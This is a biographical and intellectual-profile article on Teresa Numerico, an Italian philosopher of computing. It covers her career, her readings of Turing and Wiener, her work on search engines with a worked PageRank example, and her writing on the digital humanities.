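# Teresa Numerico, historian and philosopher of computing

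## Education, academic posts and present role

Teresa Numerico is an Italian philosopher of science and historian of computing. She is an associate professor at Roma Tre, a public university in Rome. Her early research dealt with Alan Turing and what he meant by machine intelligence. She then wrote about search engines and the use of computers in the humanities. Since the later 2010s, most of her publications have concerned the politics and reliability of AI systems that draw conclusions from very large datasets. She also writes for the Italian press.

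Her main books are *Alan Turing e l'intelligenza delle macchine* (2005), *Web Dragons* (2007, with Ian Witten and Marco Gori), *L'umanista digitale* (2010, with Domenico Fiormonte and Francesca Tomasi) and *Big Data e algoritmi* (2021).

The fullest account of Numerico's career is her own *Curriculum vitae* (2023), dated 30 January of that year. Roma Tre's staff lists and two conference biographies agree with it on the posts they cover, though speakers usually supply such biographies themselves.

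### Logic in Rome and a doctorate in Bari

Numerico took her first degree, in philosophy, at La Sapienza in Rome in April 1993, with the top mark of 110 out of 110 and honours. The logician Carlo Cellucci supervised her dissertation on the birth of computability theory between the 1930s and the 1950s. Computability theory is the branch of logic that studies which problems can be solved by following a fixed mechanical procedure. One of its basic tools is the Turing machine, an abstract model of a computing device that Alan Turing described in 1936. The dissertation was about what this theory had offered the people who designed actual machines in the 1940s.

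From May to October 1994, Numerico took a European master's degree in epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and information technology on a European Community scholarship. The universities of Marne-la-Vallée, near Paris, and Bari ran the degree together. She stayed with Bari for her doctorate in the history of computer science, from March 1995 to June 1999. Her supervisors were Donald Gillies from King's College London and Paolo Freguglia from the University of Chieti. Her thesis compared Turing's ideas about machines with those of other British and American pioneers.

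Alongside philosophy, Numerico learned a fair amount of practical computing. In October 1995 she had a grant for a course at the University of San Marino that introduced students of the human sciences to the programming language Scheme. Between February and June 1996 she took a 350-hour course on relational databases, which store information as linked tables, and on SQL, the language for querying them. She also lists a good knowledge of Prolog, a language in which the programmer writes facts and rules and the computer draws inferences from them. This gave her some practical experience of putting material into databases, and much of her later work is about what happens to a subject when someone does that.

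She also held a junior role at La Sapienza, giving undergraduate tutorials in logic, mathematical logic and philosophy of science from November 1993 to May 1996. She helped organise the January 1996 conference of the Italian Society of Logic and Philosophy of Sciences and edited the society's newsletter.

### Media companies, 1998–2001

In January 1998, a year and a half before she completed her doctorate, Numerico joined the marketing department of Stream, an Italian pay-television company. She managed its advertising, both the buying of space and the creative side, handled communication for its website project, and advised on the business plan for an online shop.

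In October 1999 she moved to the Italian branch of Turner Broadcasting System, the American company behind CNN and Cartoon Network. As marketing manager she set up the marketing department, ran the publicity for the launch of CNN's Italian website and produced Cartoon Network's Italian site. From May 2000 to May 2001 she was the branch's business development manager for new media. In that role she led the project that put CNN Italia on mobile phones by text message and WAP, an early form of mobile web access. She also advised the chief executive on how to package content for mobile operators, broadband companies and interactive television, and coordinated the licensing contracts.

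She then consulted for Turner from June to October 2001 on a broadband version of Cartoon Network for the Italian portal Virgilio. From February to May 2002, she wrote texts and was scientific consultant for RAI, the public broadcaster. RAI was producing television and web courses for the European Computer Driving Licence, a certificate of basic computer skills.

Numerico was selling content for phones and broadband before Facebook existed, so she learned about the commercial side of the web early. How much these years shaped her later criticism of digital platforms is guesswork, and her research continued to focus on Turing for some time afterwards.

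### Salerno and London, 2001–2008

In June 2001, while still consulting, she returned to academia with a two-year postdoctoral fellowship in the department of communication science at the University of Salerno. She studied the early history of the computer and its consequences for the mind-body problem, the question of how mental life relates to the physical body.

In 2003 she and A. Vespignani published an edited textbook, *Informatica per le scienze umanistiche* ("Computer science for the humanities"). Her speaker's biography in *Museums and the Web 2005 Speakers* (Archives & Museum Informatics, 2005) lists the book and some teaching that is missing from her CV. At the University of Bologna she taught humanities computing in the philosophy faculty and computing for museums in a master's course for managers of science museums. At Salerno she taught the theory and techniques of new media.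 The textbook and the Bologna courses belong to what most people now call digital humanities, research and teaching that combine computing with the study of texts, history and culture. The biography gives no dates for the Bologna teaching, some of which may fall between June 2003 and May 2004, a period for which her CV lists no post.

She then held a fellowship from the Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, at London South Bank University from June 2004 to April 2005. She worked there under the computer scientist Jonathan Bowen on an interdisciplinary project about computing and philosophy. Her subject at the 2005 Museums and the Web conference was search engines and online access to museums, so she had already started on the theme of her next book.

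In January 2005, before the fellowship ended, she began her first permanent post, as a lecturer in philosophy of science in Salerno's department of communication sciences. She held it until October 2008. Although her title was in philosophy of science, her two undergraduate courses were the theory and techniques of new media and a laboratory in web design. Her book on Turing came out in the first year of this post and *Web Dragons* in the third.

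### Roma Tre since 2008

Numerico moved to Roma Tre in November 2008, again as a lecturer in philosophy of science. "Lecturer" is her own translation; a 2014 University of Alberta conference page, *Numerico*, lists the same job as "assistant professor in logic and philosophy of science". In October 2012 she obtained the national qualification that Italian law requires for associate professors. The qualification does not guarantee a post, and she became an associate professor in November 2014.

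As a lecturer, Numerico still taught a good deal of logic, including the history of logic and computer science for postgraduates and the philosophical problems of logic for doctoral students. She also taught an undergraduate course on the epistemology of new media and a computing laboratory for future publishers and journalists.

Her historical research had meanwhile expanded from Turing to cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, which began in the 1940s. Its central idea is feedback, in which a system detects the effect of its last action and adjusts the next one, as a thermostat does. In 2010 she published an article on how Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named cybernetics, contributed to the origins of Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. In 2013 she and Roberto Cordeschi wrote the entry on cybernetics in Italy for a volume of the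 *Enciclopedia Italiana*.

By January 2023 her course titles had shifted towards technology and society. She was teaching postgraduates philosophy of technology, the history and theory of computer science, and a laboratory of technology, culture and society. Only the undergraduate course on the epistemology of new media remained from her earlier teaching, and its reading lists give a fair idea of how her interests moved. The course had the same general heading, "Data, control and freedom", in 2018/19 and 2023/24, but the reading changed. According to Roma Tre, students in 2018/19 read chapters of *The Digital Humanist*, the 2015 English book she wrote with Fiormonte and Tomasi, and *Tecnologie del dominio* by the collective Ippolita. The course description focused on who collects personal data, for what purpose, and where the limits should lie. In 2023/24 the set text was Kate Crawford's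 *Atlas of AI*, a study of the labour, minerals and data that AI consumes, and Roma Tre described the aim as understanding what is at stake when digital platforms feed data to AI.

The research behind that change was about machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples instead of receiving them from a programmer. A spam filter, for example, can learn which features go with spam from thousands of messages that people have already sorted. Numerico combined her early and recent subjects in February 2020, when she lectured to doctoral students in digital humanities at Bologna on Turing's legacy and machine learning. *Big Data e algoritmi* followed in 2021.

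From 2017 to 2021 she also coordinated an international project on the aesthetics and politics of online identity. Her partners were John Cabot University, an American university in Rome, and the Institute of Network Cultures in Amsterdam. The project began with a conference in May 2017 and ended with a collection of essays, *The Aesthetics and Politics of the Online Self* (2021), which she edited with Geert Lovink, Peter Sarram and Donatella Della Ratta.

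### Rank, teaching and doctoral work in 2026

Roma Tre (2026) still listed Numerico as an associate professor in the 17 May version of the official form for its undergraduate degree in communication studies. She is one of the degree's 21 reference teachers, the staff who count towards the minimum that the Italian ministry sets for each course of study, and her field there is logic and philosophy of science. Roma Tre (2025) gave her the same rank in the November version, so she has held it continuously since November 2014.

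Roma Tre's *Didattica erogata 2026/2027* (2026) assigns her a master's course, "Filosofia, tecnologia e società" (philosophy, technology and society). The course carries 6 credits and runs for 36 hours in the first semester. It belongs to the master's degree in information, publishing and journalism, but students of the philosophy master's also attend. Roma Tre's list for 2025/26 assigned her the same course. The moral philosopher Mario De Caro teaches a separate course on ethics and artificial intelligence in the philosophy master's, which is twice as long as hers.

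Numerico's work on doctoral boards and examinations has been mostly outside her own university, Roma Tre. She served on a thesis committee at the University of Lyon in September 2021 and examined a candidate from the University of Canterbury in New Zealand in February 2022. In January 2023 she was on the board of the philosophy doctorate at Tor Vergata, another public university in Rome. She is not on the board of Roma Tre's own philosophy doctorate for the cycle planned to start in January 2026, though she may still teach or examine doctoral students there. The university's accreditation request to the ministry, the *Modulo Proposta Accreditamento dei dottorati*, lists 20 board members from Italian universities and five from foreign ones, and does not include her.

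### Writing for newspapers

Numerico has written for two national dailies of the Italian left. The first was *l'Unità*, which Antonio Gramsci founded and which was for decades the paper of the Italian Communist Party. By her own count, she published 24 articles on its culture pages between August 2011 and April 2014, mainly about how science and technology affect society. She stopped writing for it because the paper ran out of money and closed.

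In October 2015 she began writing for the culture pages of *il manifesto* about the philosophy of technology, especially technology's political and social effects. She had published 69 articles there by January 2023. She averaged roughly nine articles a year at both papers.

She has also written for magazines. The online review *Alfabeta2* published her article on "intelligent devices" in medicine in November 2017, and the geopolitical journal *Limes* published her essay on the need to rethink artificial intelligence in December 2022. That same month, the blog of the Institute of Network Cultures published her interview with Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias, two scholars of media and data. She has also given talks to audiences outside the university. In October 2016, she spoke about fairness in data analysis at an event on big data held by the communication workers' branch of the trade union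 CGIL.

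## Turing, cybernetics and the idea of machine intelligence

Most of Numerico's historical writing is about what Alan Turing thought machines were for. Her 1999 doctoral thesis covers his work from computability theory to the project for an "electronic brain". In it, she asked which tasks he expected machines to do and how his ideas compared with those of other pioneers.

*Alan Turing e l'intelligenza delle macchine* (Numerico, 2005) is an intellectual biography that follows Turing from his work on logic in the 1930s through wartime codebreaking to his post-war work on computers. Numerico thinks it is too narrow to associate Turing only with an abstract machine and a test of machine intelligence, as most people do, because Turing also considered machines that organise themselves, learn from their mistakes and choose some of their moves at random. Researchers in both cybernetics and AI later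 claimed him as a founder, but Numerico argues that he does not fit easily into either field.

Her chapter "From Turing Machine to 'Electronic Brain'", in Copeland's *Alan Turing's Electronic Brain*, covers the middle of this story. Her CV dates the chapter to 2012, the year of the paperback, but a library record shows that the hardback came out in 2005 as *Alan Turing's Automatic Computing Engine*.

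### From a limit on calculation to a computer

In 1928 the German mathematician David Hilbert asked for a mechanical procedure that would decide whether any given statement of formal logic can be proved. To show that no such procedure exists, Turing first had to say what a mechanical procedure is. In 1936 he started from a person calculating on paper. Longo's *Lettera a Turing* (2018) quotes passages in which the paper has squares "like a child's arithmetic book" and the person's next step depends only on the symbols in view and on a "state of mind". A Turing machine replaces this person with a device that has a finite number of states, a tape of squares and a table of instructions that gives the next step for each combination of state and symbol.

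A table of instructions is a string of symbols, so a tape can hold it. Turing described a universal machine that reads the table of any other machine from its tape and does whatever that machine would do.

Turing also used the tables to prove his negative result. Suppose that some machine could inspect any table and report whether the machine it describes would go on printing 0s and 1s for ever. A machine could then list all the tables that pass, take the first digit of the first table's sequence, the second digit of the second's and so on, and swap every 0 for a 1 and every 1 for a 0. Because a machine can produce the resulting sequence, it should be in the list, but it differs from every sequence there in at least one digit. The inspecting machine therefore cannot exist, and Turing derived from this a negative answer to Hilbert's question.

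To an engineer, the universal machine is a single device that can do many jobs because its program is stored in the same memory as its data. In 1936 nobody had a memory fast and large enough to make that practical. Wartime electronics changed this, and at the end of 1945 Turing wrote "Proposed Electronic Calculator", his design for the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE) at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. *Alan Turing*, a history on a University of Auckland site, calls it the first relatively complete specification of an electronic stored-program computer.

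The design's influence is harder to judge. Carpenter and Doran (2014), in *Turing's Zeitgeist*, found that all its formative ideas reappeared in the computer industry over the next fifteen years, but could not tell to what extent other engineers had learned of them from Turing or rediscovered them. Even the mathematician Max Newman, who had taught Turing, left the design out of his 1955 memoir of him, as *The Alan Turing Internet Scrapbook* points out.

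Numerico gives theory an important but limited part in this development. Her 1993 dissertation presented computability theory as a foundation that the builders of the 1940s could use for their practical aims. In a later chapter, *From Turing Machine to Electronic Brain*, she contrasts Turing's attitudes in 1936 and 1945. In 1936 he had "complete trust" that a table of instructions could achieve whatever the programmer wanted. By 1945 he had a different view of what a stored-program computer would need to do "intelligent" tasks. His design differed from both the universal machine and the computer described in the "First Draft", the report by the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann that shaped American computers.

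"Complete trust" is an odd way to describe a paper whose main theorem is that no table can do certain things, though Turing did trust that a table could do anything a human clerk could do by rule. The change Numerico sees in 1945 is easier to document. The ACE report suggests that the machine might play very good chess if its users accepted occasional serious mistakes. Turing also let programs alter any part of their own instructions, whereas von Neumann's draft let them change only the addresses, which specify where in memory to find a number. In a 1947 lecture, Turing said that a machine able to alter its instructions could learn from experience. He added that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. This was his answer to anyone who took the theorems of the 1930s as proof that machines cannot think, since those theorems apply only to machines that never make mistakes.

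Other scholars stress the continuity of Turing's work more than Numerico does. *The problem of developing a computing machine* presents his work on computing, logic and philosophy as one connected whole. Numerico does not deny the connection, but thinks Turing had to change his idea of logic before he could plan an intelligent machine.

### Intuition, training and initiative

Numerico dates the start of that change to 1939. Her 2010 paper *The New Machine* begins with Turing's doctoral work at Princeton, which divided mathematical reasoning into intuition and ingenuity. Intuition means making spontaneous judgements without conscious reasoning, and ingenuity means arranging propositions, figures or drawings so that those judgements become hard to doubt. Turing concluded that no formal logic could remove the need for intuition altogether.

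Turing took this further in two letters to Newman, one of them written in April 1940. He wanted to hit on a proof and then check it, rather than work through a list of all possible proofs. He also imagined different proof-checking machines for different sets of proofs, with the mathematician using intuition to choose between the machines. In Numerico's reading, logic here becomes a tool for discovery as well as a guarantee of correctness.

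The most important text in her account is "Intelligent Machinery", the report Turing wrote in 1948 after a sabbatical year at Cambridge. The laboratory's director, Charles Darwin, criticised it severely, and it remained unpublished until 1968. In it Turing describes "unorganised machines" made of simple standard units connected largely at random. His model was the cortex of an infant, which has little definite function until training gives it some.

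One variety of unorganised machine, the P-type, has no tape and starts with an incomplete table. When it reaches a situation that the table does not cover, it picks an action at random and enters it provisionally. A trainer then sends either a "pain" signal, which cancels the provisional entry, or a "pleasure" signal, which makes it permanent. After many rounds the table fills with behaviour that the trainer approves of, although nobody wrote it in advance. Numerico points out that the 1936 machine is universal from the start and is unaffected by its surroundings, while an unorganised machine can become universal only through outside interference. Turing thought that even universality was not enough for intelligence. He called obedience to instructions "discipline" and the rest of what intelligence requires "initiative", which he admitted he could not define more exactly.

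She then compares Turing with Norbert Wiener and von Neumann, who were also rethinking machines in 1948. Turing wanted a machine that could do what people regarded as distinctively human. Wiener wanted machines that communicate well with people, with each other and with their surroundings. Von Neumann wanted an automaton that could build a copy of itself at least as complex as the original. Turing also thought mistakes were useful for learning, while von Neumann treated them as component failures that any realistic theory had to allow for. Numerico calls the three men's shared turn away from classical logic a second "confluence of ideas", and considers it much more important than the first computer projects of 1945. Her case depends on similarities between the texts, and she does not claim that the men got their ideas from one another. Wiener visited Turing in 1947, but a few meetings cannot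 show that they shared a programme.

### The imitation game

Turing's best-known proposal came two years later in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950; in Italian, *Macchine calcolatrici e intelligenza*). He begins with a party game in which an interrogator puts typed questions to a man and a woman in another room to find out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing replaces the question "Can machines think?" with whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play the game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning.

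In *Language and communication in Turing's machine intelligence* (2016, in a journal issue dated 2015), Numerico reads the imitation game as showing that people attribute intelligence to a machine socially, through interaction. On her reading, Turing valued language chiefly as a means of communication, whereas classical logic treated it as a means of representing facts. She had already lectured on intelligence in Turing as a "social process" in Rome in October 2012.

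In *Google AI and Turing's Social Definition of Intelligence*, Numerico (2015) cites two passages from Turing as evidence for this social definition. In 1948 Turing wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on its properties. If we can predict its behaviour or see little plan in it, we are not tempted to call it intelligent. In 1950 he predicted that by the end of the century "the use of words and general educated opinion" would have changed so much that people could speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted.

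The 1948 report gives her further support. Its last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", ends with a small experiment in which a weak chess player tries to tell whether the moves come from another weak player or from someone following a written program. Turing also wrote in the report that a person in isolation develops no intellectual power, and compared the search for new ideas to the work of a whole community. Edmonds and Gershenson reach a related view by a different argument in *Learning, Social Intelligence and the Turing Test*, where they argue that passing the test takes repeated interaction in which the machine adapts to its human partner.

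Numerico applied the idea to DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014. One of its programs had learned to play the arcade game Breakout using only the screen's pixels and the score. She doubted that skill at a 1970s game was very relevant to real-world problems, and thought the public's readiness to see it as a great advance might be one of the changes in the meaning of "intelligence" that Turing had predicted. She also complained that the researchers had compared their algorithm to dopamine neurons without a convincing argument. This is unfair, since neuroscientists had published evidence for that comparison in the 1990s. She was also suspicious of AI because projects that Turing listed in 1948, including translation and mathematics, had remained unaccomplished for so long. Current systems do both very well, so that objection is out of date.

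The same paper criticises the ethics board that Google set up for DeepMind, because it left the company supervising itself. If what counts as intelligent depends partly on public opinion, a firm that both builds the machines and judges their use has a good deal of influence over the definition.

The forecast about words has come only partly true. People now talk about machines thinking, but many also demand more before calling a machine intelligent. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how standards for humanlike intelligence shift as systems pass successive benchmarks. This fits the view that observers' attitudes matter, but Numerico expected people to accept whatever machines could do as a reasonable definition of machine intelligence, and that has not happened so far. The philosopher Rapaport (2026) comes close to her position,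 arguing that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether we take a language model to be intelligent.

### Did Turing want a different kind of machine?

Numerico claims that Turing did not believe in the computational model of intelligence. Following the mathematician Giuseppe Longo, she distinguishes between imitating a brain and modelling one. A brain changes continuously, while a digital computer moves in separate steps, so the computer could at best "cheat", producing behaviour that a jury of non-experts would take for intelligent. (The jury comes from a 1952 radio discussion, whereas Turing's 1950 paper has a single interrogator.) Numerico thinks Turing expected real intelligence only from a machine with an architecture like the brain's.

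Andrew Hodges, Turing's biographer, reads him very differently. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Turing*, Hodges argues that Turing once linked intuition to steps no machine could compute, but gave up this view around the time of the war. Turing came to think that computable operations were enough for everything the brain does, including original work, because a complex program can develop behaviour that nobody explicitly put there. On this view, an ordinary computer could acquire learning and initiative.

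Turing's texts favour Hodges on this point. In 1948 Turing said, in a passage that Numerico herself discusses, that brains could have worked in separate steps without losing their essential properties. He trained his P-type machine on paper, and hoped to simulate such machines on electronic computers once these were running. In 1950 he admitted only digital computers to the imitation game. He conceded that a computer differs from a continuous nervous system, but argued that the interrogator could not exploit the difference.

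Her social reading is still tenable, but it needs limits. Turing opened the 1950 paper by calling it absurd to settle the meaning of "think" by something like a Gallup poll. He also allowed that a machine might think in a way very unlike ours and do badly at the game. Turrini (2025), in *Inhabiting the uncomputable*, accordingly treats passing the test as a sufficient condition for intelligence rather than a definition of it, so a machine that fails might still be intelligent even if the interrogator judges otherwise.

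In *The imitation game*, a paper that Roma Tre's research archive lists as in press, Numerico argues that Turing took from Ludwig Wittgenstein the idea that words work as tools within a social setting. Their views are similar, but it is much harder to show that Wittgenstein influenced Turing. The two men argued at Wittgenstein's Cambridge lectures in 1939, but mostly about mathematics, and Turing does not mention Wittgenstein in his 1950 paper.

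### The oracle machine

The 1939 paper on intuition also introduced the oracle machine, which Numerico later described wrongly. Turing imagined some unspecified means of answering a class of questions about numbers that no Turing machine can answer in general. He called it "a kind of oracle" and said only that it could not be a machine. An oracle machine follows a table of instructions like any other machine, but at certain points it consults the oracle, and its next step depends on the reply. The oracle is always correct, so the same question always gets the same answer. Turing then reused his 1936 argument to show that there are also questions that no oracle machine can settle.

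Numerico contributed an article on AI and digital representation to a round table that Giovanni Semi introduced in *Presentazione* (2025). A footnote there says that Turing coined the term "oracle" for a machine that made random decisions under certain conditions. That description fits the "partially random" machines of his 1948 report. Random choices would not give a machine an oracle's powers, because a Turing machine that can toss a fair coin still cannot reliably compute any function that an ordinary one cannot.

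This looks like a slip of memory, since the table of contents of Numerico's 2005 book lists the oracle machine in the chapter on Princeton and partially random machines in the chapter on simulating intelligence. But the mistake matters because the footnote uses this history to explain why people now call predictive AI systems oracles. Those systems make estimates and can be wrong, whereas Turing's oracle is right by definition. They are similar in that neither comes with an explanation, as Turing declined to say how his oracle worked.

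### Wiener, Arpanet and cybernetics in Italy

Numerico's work on cybernetics extends the comparison between Turing and Wiener. Wiener saw control as a special case of communication, because an order is a kind of message. He also expected messages between people and machines, and between machines, to play a growing part in society. Von Neumann had doubts about the scientific side of this programme. In a late 1946 letter that Numerico discusses, he told Wiener that the human nervous system was too complex to start from and proposed studying much simpler organisms. Numerico places Turing between the two men. In 1951 Turing wrote to the biologist J. Z. Young that his own mathematical theory of how embryos take shape might clarify what structures a brain can have.

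Her 2010 article on the origins of Arpanet credits Wiener with a "cognitive contribution", meaning that he contributed ideas. Those ideas most likely reached Arpanet through the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who had attended Wiener's weekly discussions in Cambridge, Massachusetts. According to The Conversation's *How the Internet was born*, Licklider was the first head of the computing office that the US defence research agency ARPA created in 1962. Wiener did not design the network, whose basic technique of splitting messages into small packets came from Paul Baran in the United States and, independently, from Donald Davies at the National Physical Laboratory, where Davies had earlier worked on Turing's ACE.

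Numerico wrote several pieces on cybernetics with Roberto Cordeschi, a historian of the field. *Norbert Wiener's vision of the 'information society'* (Numerico and Cordeschi, 2010) discusses Wiener's concerns about copyright, scientists' responsibility in war and the social control that digital devices make possible. Their 2012 chapter covers ethics and politics from cybernetics to the internet. These subjects are closer to her later work than anything in the Turing book.

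Their 2013 encyclopaedia entry covered cybernetics in Italy, where Naples was an early centre of the subject. Tamburrini relates in *Dal Gruppo di Cibernetica dell'Istituto di Fisica Teorica al Corso di Laurea* that the physicist Eduardo Caianiello's institute formed a cybernetics group there in 1958 and that Wiener came to lecture that autumn. Also in 2013, Numerico and the philosopher Marcello Frixione published a profile of Turing in the online journal *Aphex*.

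In June 2021 Numerico gave a talk in Lille on what she called the "late victory" of the cybernetic approach in machine intelligence. Today's learning systems adjust themselves in response to error, much as Wiener, and Turing in 1948, had hoped. But they also run on stored-program digital computers, which fits Hodges's reading of Turing better than hers.

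## Search engines and the digital humanities

Numerico co-wrote all the books she published between her book on Turing and *Big Data e algoritmi*. Their subjects differ, but they share the idea that the tools people use to store, rank and find information also shape what they regard as knowledge. Library catalogues did this long before computers. If a cataloguer files a book under the wrong heading, few readers will find it.

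### *Web Dragons*

*Web Dragons* (Witten, Gori and Numerico), published in November 2006 with a 2007 copyright date, compares search engines to the dragons of legend because they stand between people and the web as dragons guard treasure. It also compares them with librarians, the gatekeepers of earlier centuries. A reader can ask a librarian why the library does not have a book, but the user of a search engine cannot tell what is missing from the results.

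According to Computerworld, a computer industry trade magazine, the idea for the book came up when Ian Witten visited Italy, and the University of Siena then paid for a longer stay. Witten was a computer scientist at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, where his group had developed Greenstone, free software for publishing digital libraries. Marco Gori, a computer scientist at Siena, had worked on the mathematics of ranking web pages, and Numerico contributed the philosophy. In her CV, Numerico says she wrote the opening chapter, most of chapter 6, "Who controls information?", and seven pages of the last chapter, about 56 pages in all.

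Her opening chapter starts with Plato's puzzle of how people can search for something if they do not yet know what it is. Search engines make this a practical problem, because users need the right words to find the page that would have taught them those words. The book later gives a partial answer. Someone who has forgotten the name of apple strudel could start from sweet pastries and narrow the search to those with fruit, provided that pages carried labels a program could reason with.

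The authors also use Wittgenstein's view that words get their meaning from a community's shared use of them, and suggest that the web makes knowledge public in the same way. Computerworld's reviewer liked the book, but expected this opening to bore readers who wanted to learn about the algorithms. Numerico later connected Wittgenstein with Turing's imitation game.

### How links become a ranking

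Early search engines relied largely on matching words, which is little help when a million pages contain the same word. In 1998 Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, described PageRank, a method that counts each link to a page as a vote for that page's reputation. Votes from high-scoring pages count more, and a page with several outgoing links splits its vote equally between them.

Suppose the web has only three pages. A links to B and C, B links only to C, and C links only to A. Each page starts with a score of one third. In every round, each page's score moves along its links in equal shares. Half of A's score goes to B and half to C, all of B's goes to C, and all of C's goes to A.

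| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Round 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| Round 2 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.333 |
| Round 3 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.417 |
| Final | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.400 |

A and B each have one incoming link, but A's score is twice B's. A's link comes from C, which has a high score and links only to A, while B receives only half of A's score.

The full method assumes that a reader follows a link 85 per cent of the time and otherwise jumps to a page at random. The jumps prevent a few pages that link only to each other from accumulating the whole score. The final scores are 0.388 for A, 0.215 for B and 0.397 for C.

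If a new page, D, links to C but has no incoming links, it scores 0.0375, less than a tenth of C's 0.394, however good it is. Few people scroll far down a list of results, so few will see D or link to it. Meanwhile, C attracts more readers and so more links. D's owner might cheat by creating ten dummy pages that all link to D, which would raise its score to 0.102. Because the scores always add up to one, B's score would drop from 0.196 to 0.140, although nothing about B has changed.

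According to Computerworld's summary, Witten and colleagues worried that search engines and the people who inflate their sites' rank can bury large and potentially useful parts of the web. They add that there is no sharp line between acceptable and unethical ways of making a site more visible. In practice, then, the search company decides where promotion ends and cheating begins, which gives it a good deal of control over what the public reads, even if it never removes a page.

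The argument is strongest for common queries. A page about a rare beetle competes only with other pages about that beetle, so it can come first with hardly any links. Search engines also use much besides links, so a good new page can rise without them. But for a query such as "headache" or "election", thousands of pages are relevant, so their order matters a great deal, and most users never look past the top results.

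For the future, the authors looked to peer-to-peer networks, curated digital libraries, and communities that maintain their own descriptions of documents. These would have spread the work of selection among many more people. Wikipedia is probably the closest to a success of this kind, though many of its readers reach it through a search engine.

### From *L'umanista digitale* to *The Digital Humanist*

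Numerico's next book, *L'umanista digitale* (2010), addressed the same questions for students of the humanities. It opens with a 2009 newspaper report that Google was launching a digital library of 500,000 volumes. Numerico wrote the first part, on the history of computing and the humanities, and the fourth, on searching and organising. Domenico Fiormonte wrote the part on digital writing and an appendix on the digital humanities in other countries. Francesca Tomasi wrote about representing and preserving texts.

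Fiormonte, Numerico's most frequent co-author, is a philologist, a scholar who studies how texts change as people copy, revise and print them. He and Numerico also wrote about the interdisciplinary roots of computing (2011) and Steve Jobs (2012). *Per una critica del testo digitale* (2018) collects fifteen years of his articles. According to *Recensione*, a review of the collection, Fiormonte thinks philologists should apply their methods to algorithms as well as written texts. Tomasi, a digital humanist at Bologna, brought technical knowledge of text encoding, in which an editor adds labels to a text so that a program can recognise a title, a name or a line of verse.

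The case for involving humanists in the design of digital tools rests partly on history. According to Angelini (2010), in *Book Review*, the authors think the computer grew from a calculating machine into a means of communication because its developers drew on humanistic ideas as well as better hardware. They want humanists to take up the technology before technocrats reshape their field for them. Fiormonte's subject also offers a practical reason. A scholar editing a poem that survives in three drafts needs software that keeps all three side by side. If the programmer has assumed that every work has one final text, the editor has to choose one draft, and later readers may never learn that the others existed.

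Angelini recommended the book, especially to intellectuals who are afraid of numbers. Ricardo Namora, a literary scholar at Coimbra in Portugal, disliked it. In *Missfire*, Namora (2013) complained that the authors had emptied the word "humanities" of its meaning to make room for the digital. Numerico promises a history of interaction between technology and humanistic knowledge in the first chapter, but Namora found only two humanists in it, the critics Bloom and McGann. He pointed out that literary theorists had discussed the instability of writing long before computers. He thought Tomasi's part was technically accomplished but could not see what the humanities would gain from it. He described Numerico's chapter on search as a technical account of search engines with the political and ethical problems in a shapeless appendix, though he allowed that it at least showed some social concern.

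Some of this criticism is harsh for a textbook, since students can hardly judge the politics of ranking before they know how ranking works. Namora himself thought the book might have merit as a technical introduction. But he had a point about the title, because a book called "The Digital Humanist" should explain what happens to humanists, and the Italian edition is mostly about the machines.

The English edition addresses part of this complaint, though it may not have been a response to Namora. *The Digital Humanist* (Fiormonte, Numerico and Tomasi 2015) adds the subtitle "A Critical Inquiry" and a preface by Geoffrey Rockwell, a Canadian philosopher and digital humanist. Desmond Schmidt and Christopher Ferguson translated it. Numerico kept her chapters on history and search. She and Fiormonte also wrote the introduction and a 45-page chapter, "Internet or the humanistic machine", which has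 no counterpart in the four parts of the Italian book.

### English as the default

The central claim of the 2015 edition is that "no technological instrument is culturally unbiased". Fiormonte and colleagues add that the places technology comes from too often match the social and economic interests of its producers.

ASCII, an American code from the 1960s, assigns a number to each character. It has 128 codes, enough for English but with no room for accented letters. For years, Italians who wanted to write *perché* in plain text had to drop the accent or replace it with an apostrophe, and Greek and Hindi could not be written in their own scripts at all. The American engineers who designed ASCII provided for the language they used and did not mean to exclude anyone.

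If "biased" means only that someone made choices, every tool is biased and the claim is not very informative. It is more useful when it leads people to ask who made the choices and who bears the consequences. This kind of bias can be corrected, since ASCII's successor, Unicode, covers most of the world's writing systems. Fiormonte and colleagues would not be fully satisfied with Unicode, because large technology companies, most of them American, have the main say in the body that maintains it. They want a decentralised system in which local variation counts as a strength, and they think scholars must share technical know-how to achieve it, as well as meet at conferences and on mailing lists.

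### Data and interpretation

By 2017 Numerico was concerned less with access to documents than with what scholars do with them in bulk. On 26 January that year she gave a keynote lecture, "Data versus interpretation", at the conference of the Italian association for digital humanities. She returned to the theme in Urbino that May and called the conflict "imaginary" in her title. Numerico (2018) argues in *Dati, modelli e interpretazioni* that data exist only because somebody has already interpreted something, so there are no pure data for interpretation to compete with.

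Her main opponent is Chris Anderson, who announced "the end of theory" in 2008 as editor of *Wired*. Anderson argued that all models are partial and ultimately wrong, and that researchers with enough data can do without them by finding correlations strong enough to make predictions. Numerico replies that he treats data as given and only theories as made by people. Someone has chosen which books to scan, which years to include and how to label the words, so data can be as partial as any theory. She traces the belief that data is impartial to J. C. R. Licklider, whose 1965 plan for an automated "fund of knowledge" assumed that putting knowledge into a computer's memory would leave it unchanged.

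She describes these choices in terms borrowed from a 1945 paper on models by Norbert Wiener and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. They held that the best model of a cat is a cat, and that any other model leaves part of the animal in a "closed box". Scientists open some boxes and leave others shut because the contents do not seem relevant to the problem. Numerico argues that in the digital humanities the software often determines which boxes stay shut before the scholar has thought about it.

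One of her examples is the Italian poet Aldo Palazzeschi, whose verse depends partly on how the lines are arranged on the page. She thinks no digital transcription can preserve this. That goes too far, because a scanned image keeps the layout and an editor can record the position of each line. But her point does apply to the plain text that word-counting programs normally use.

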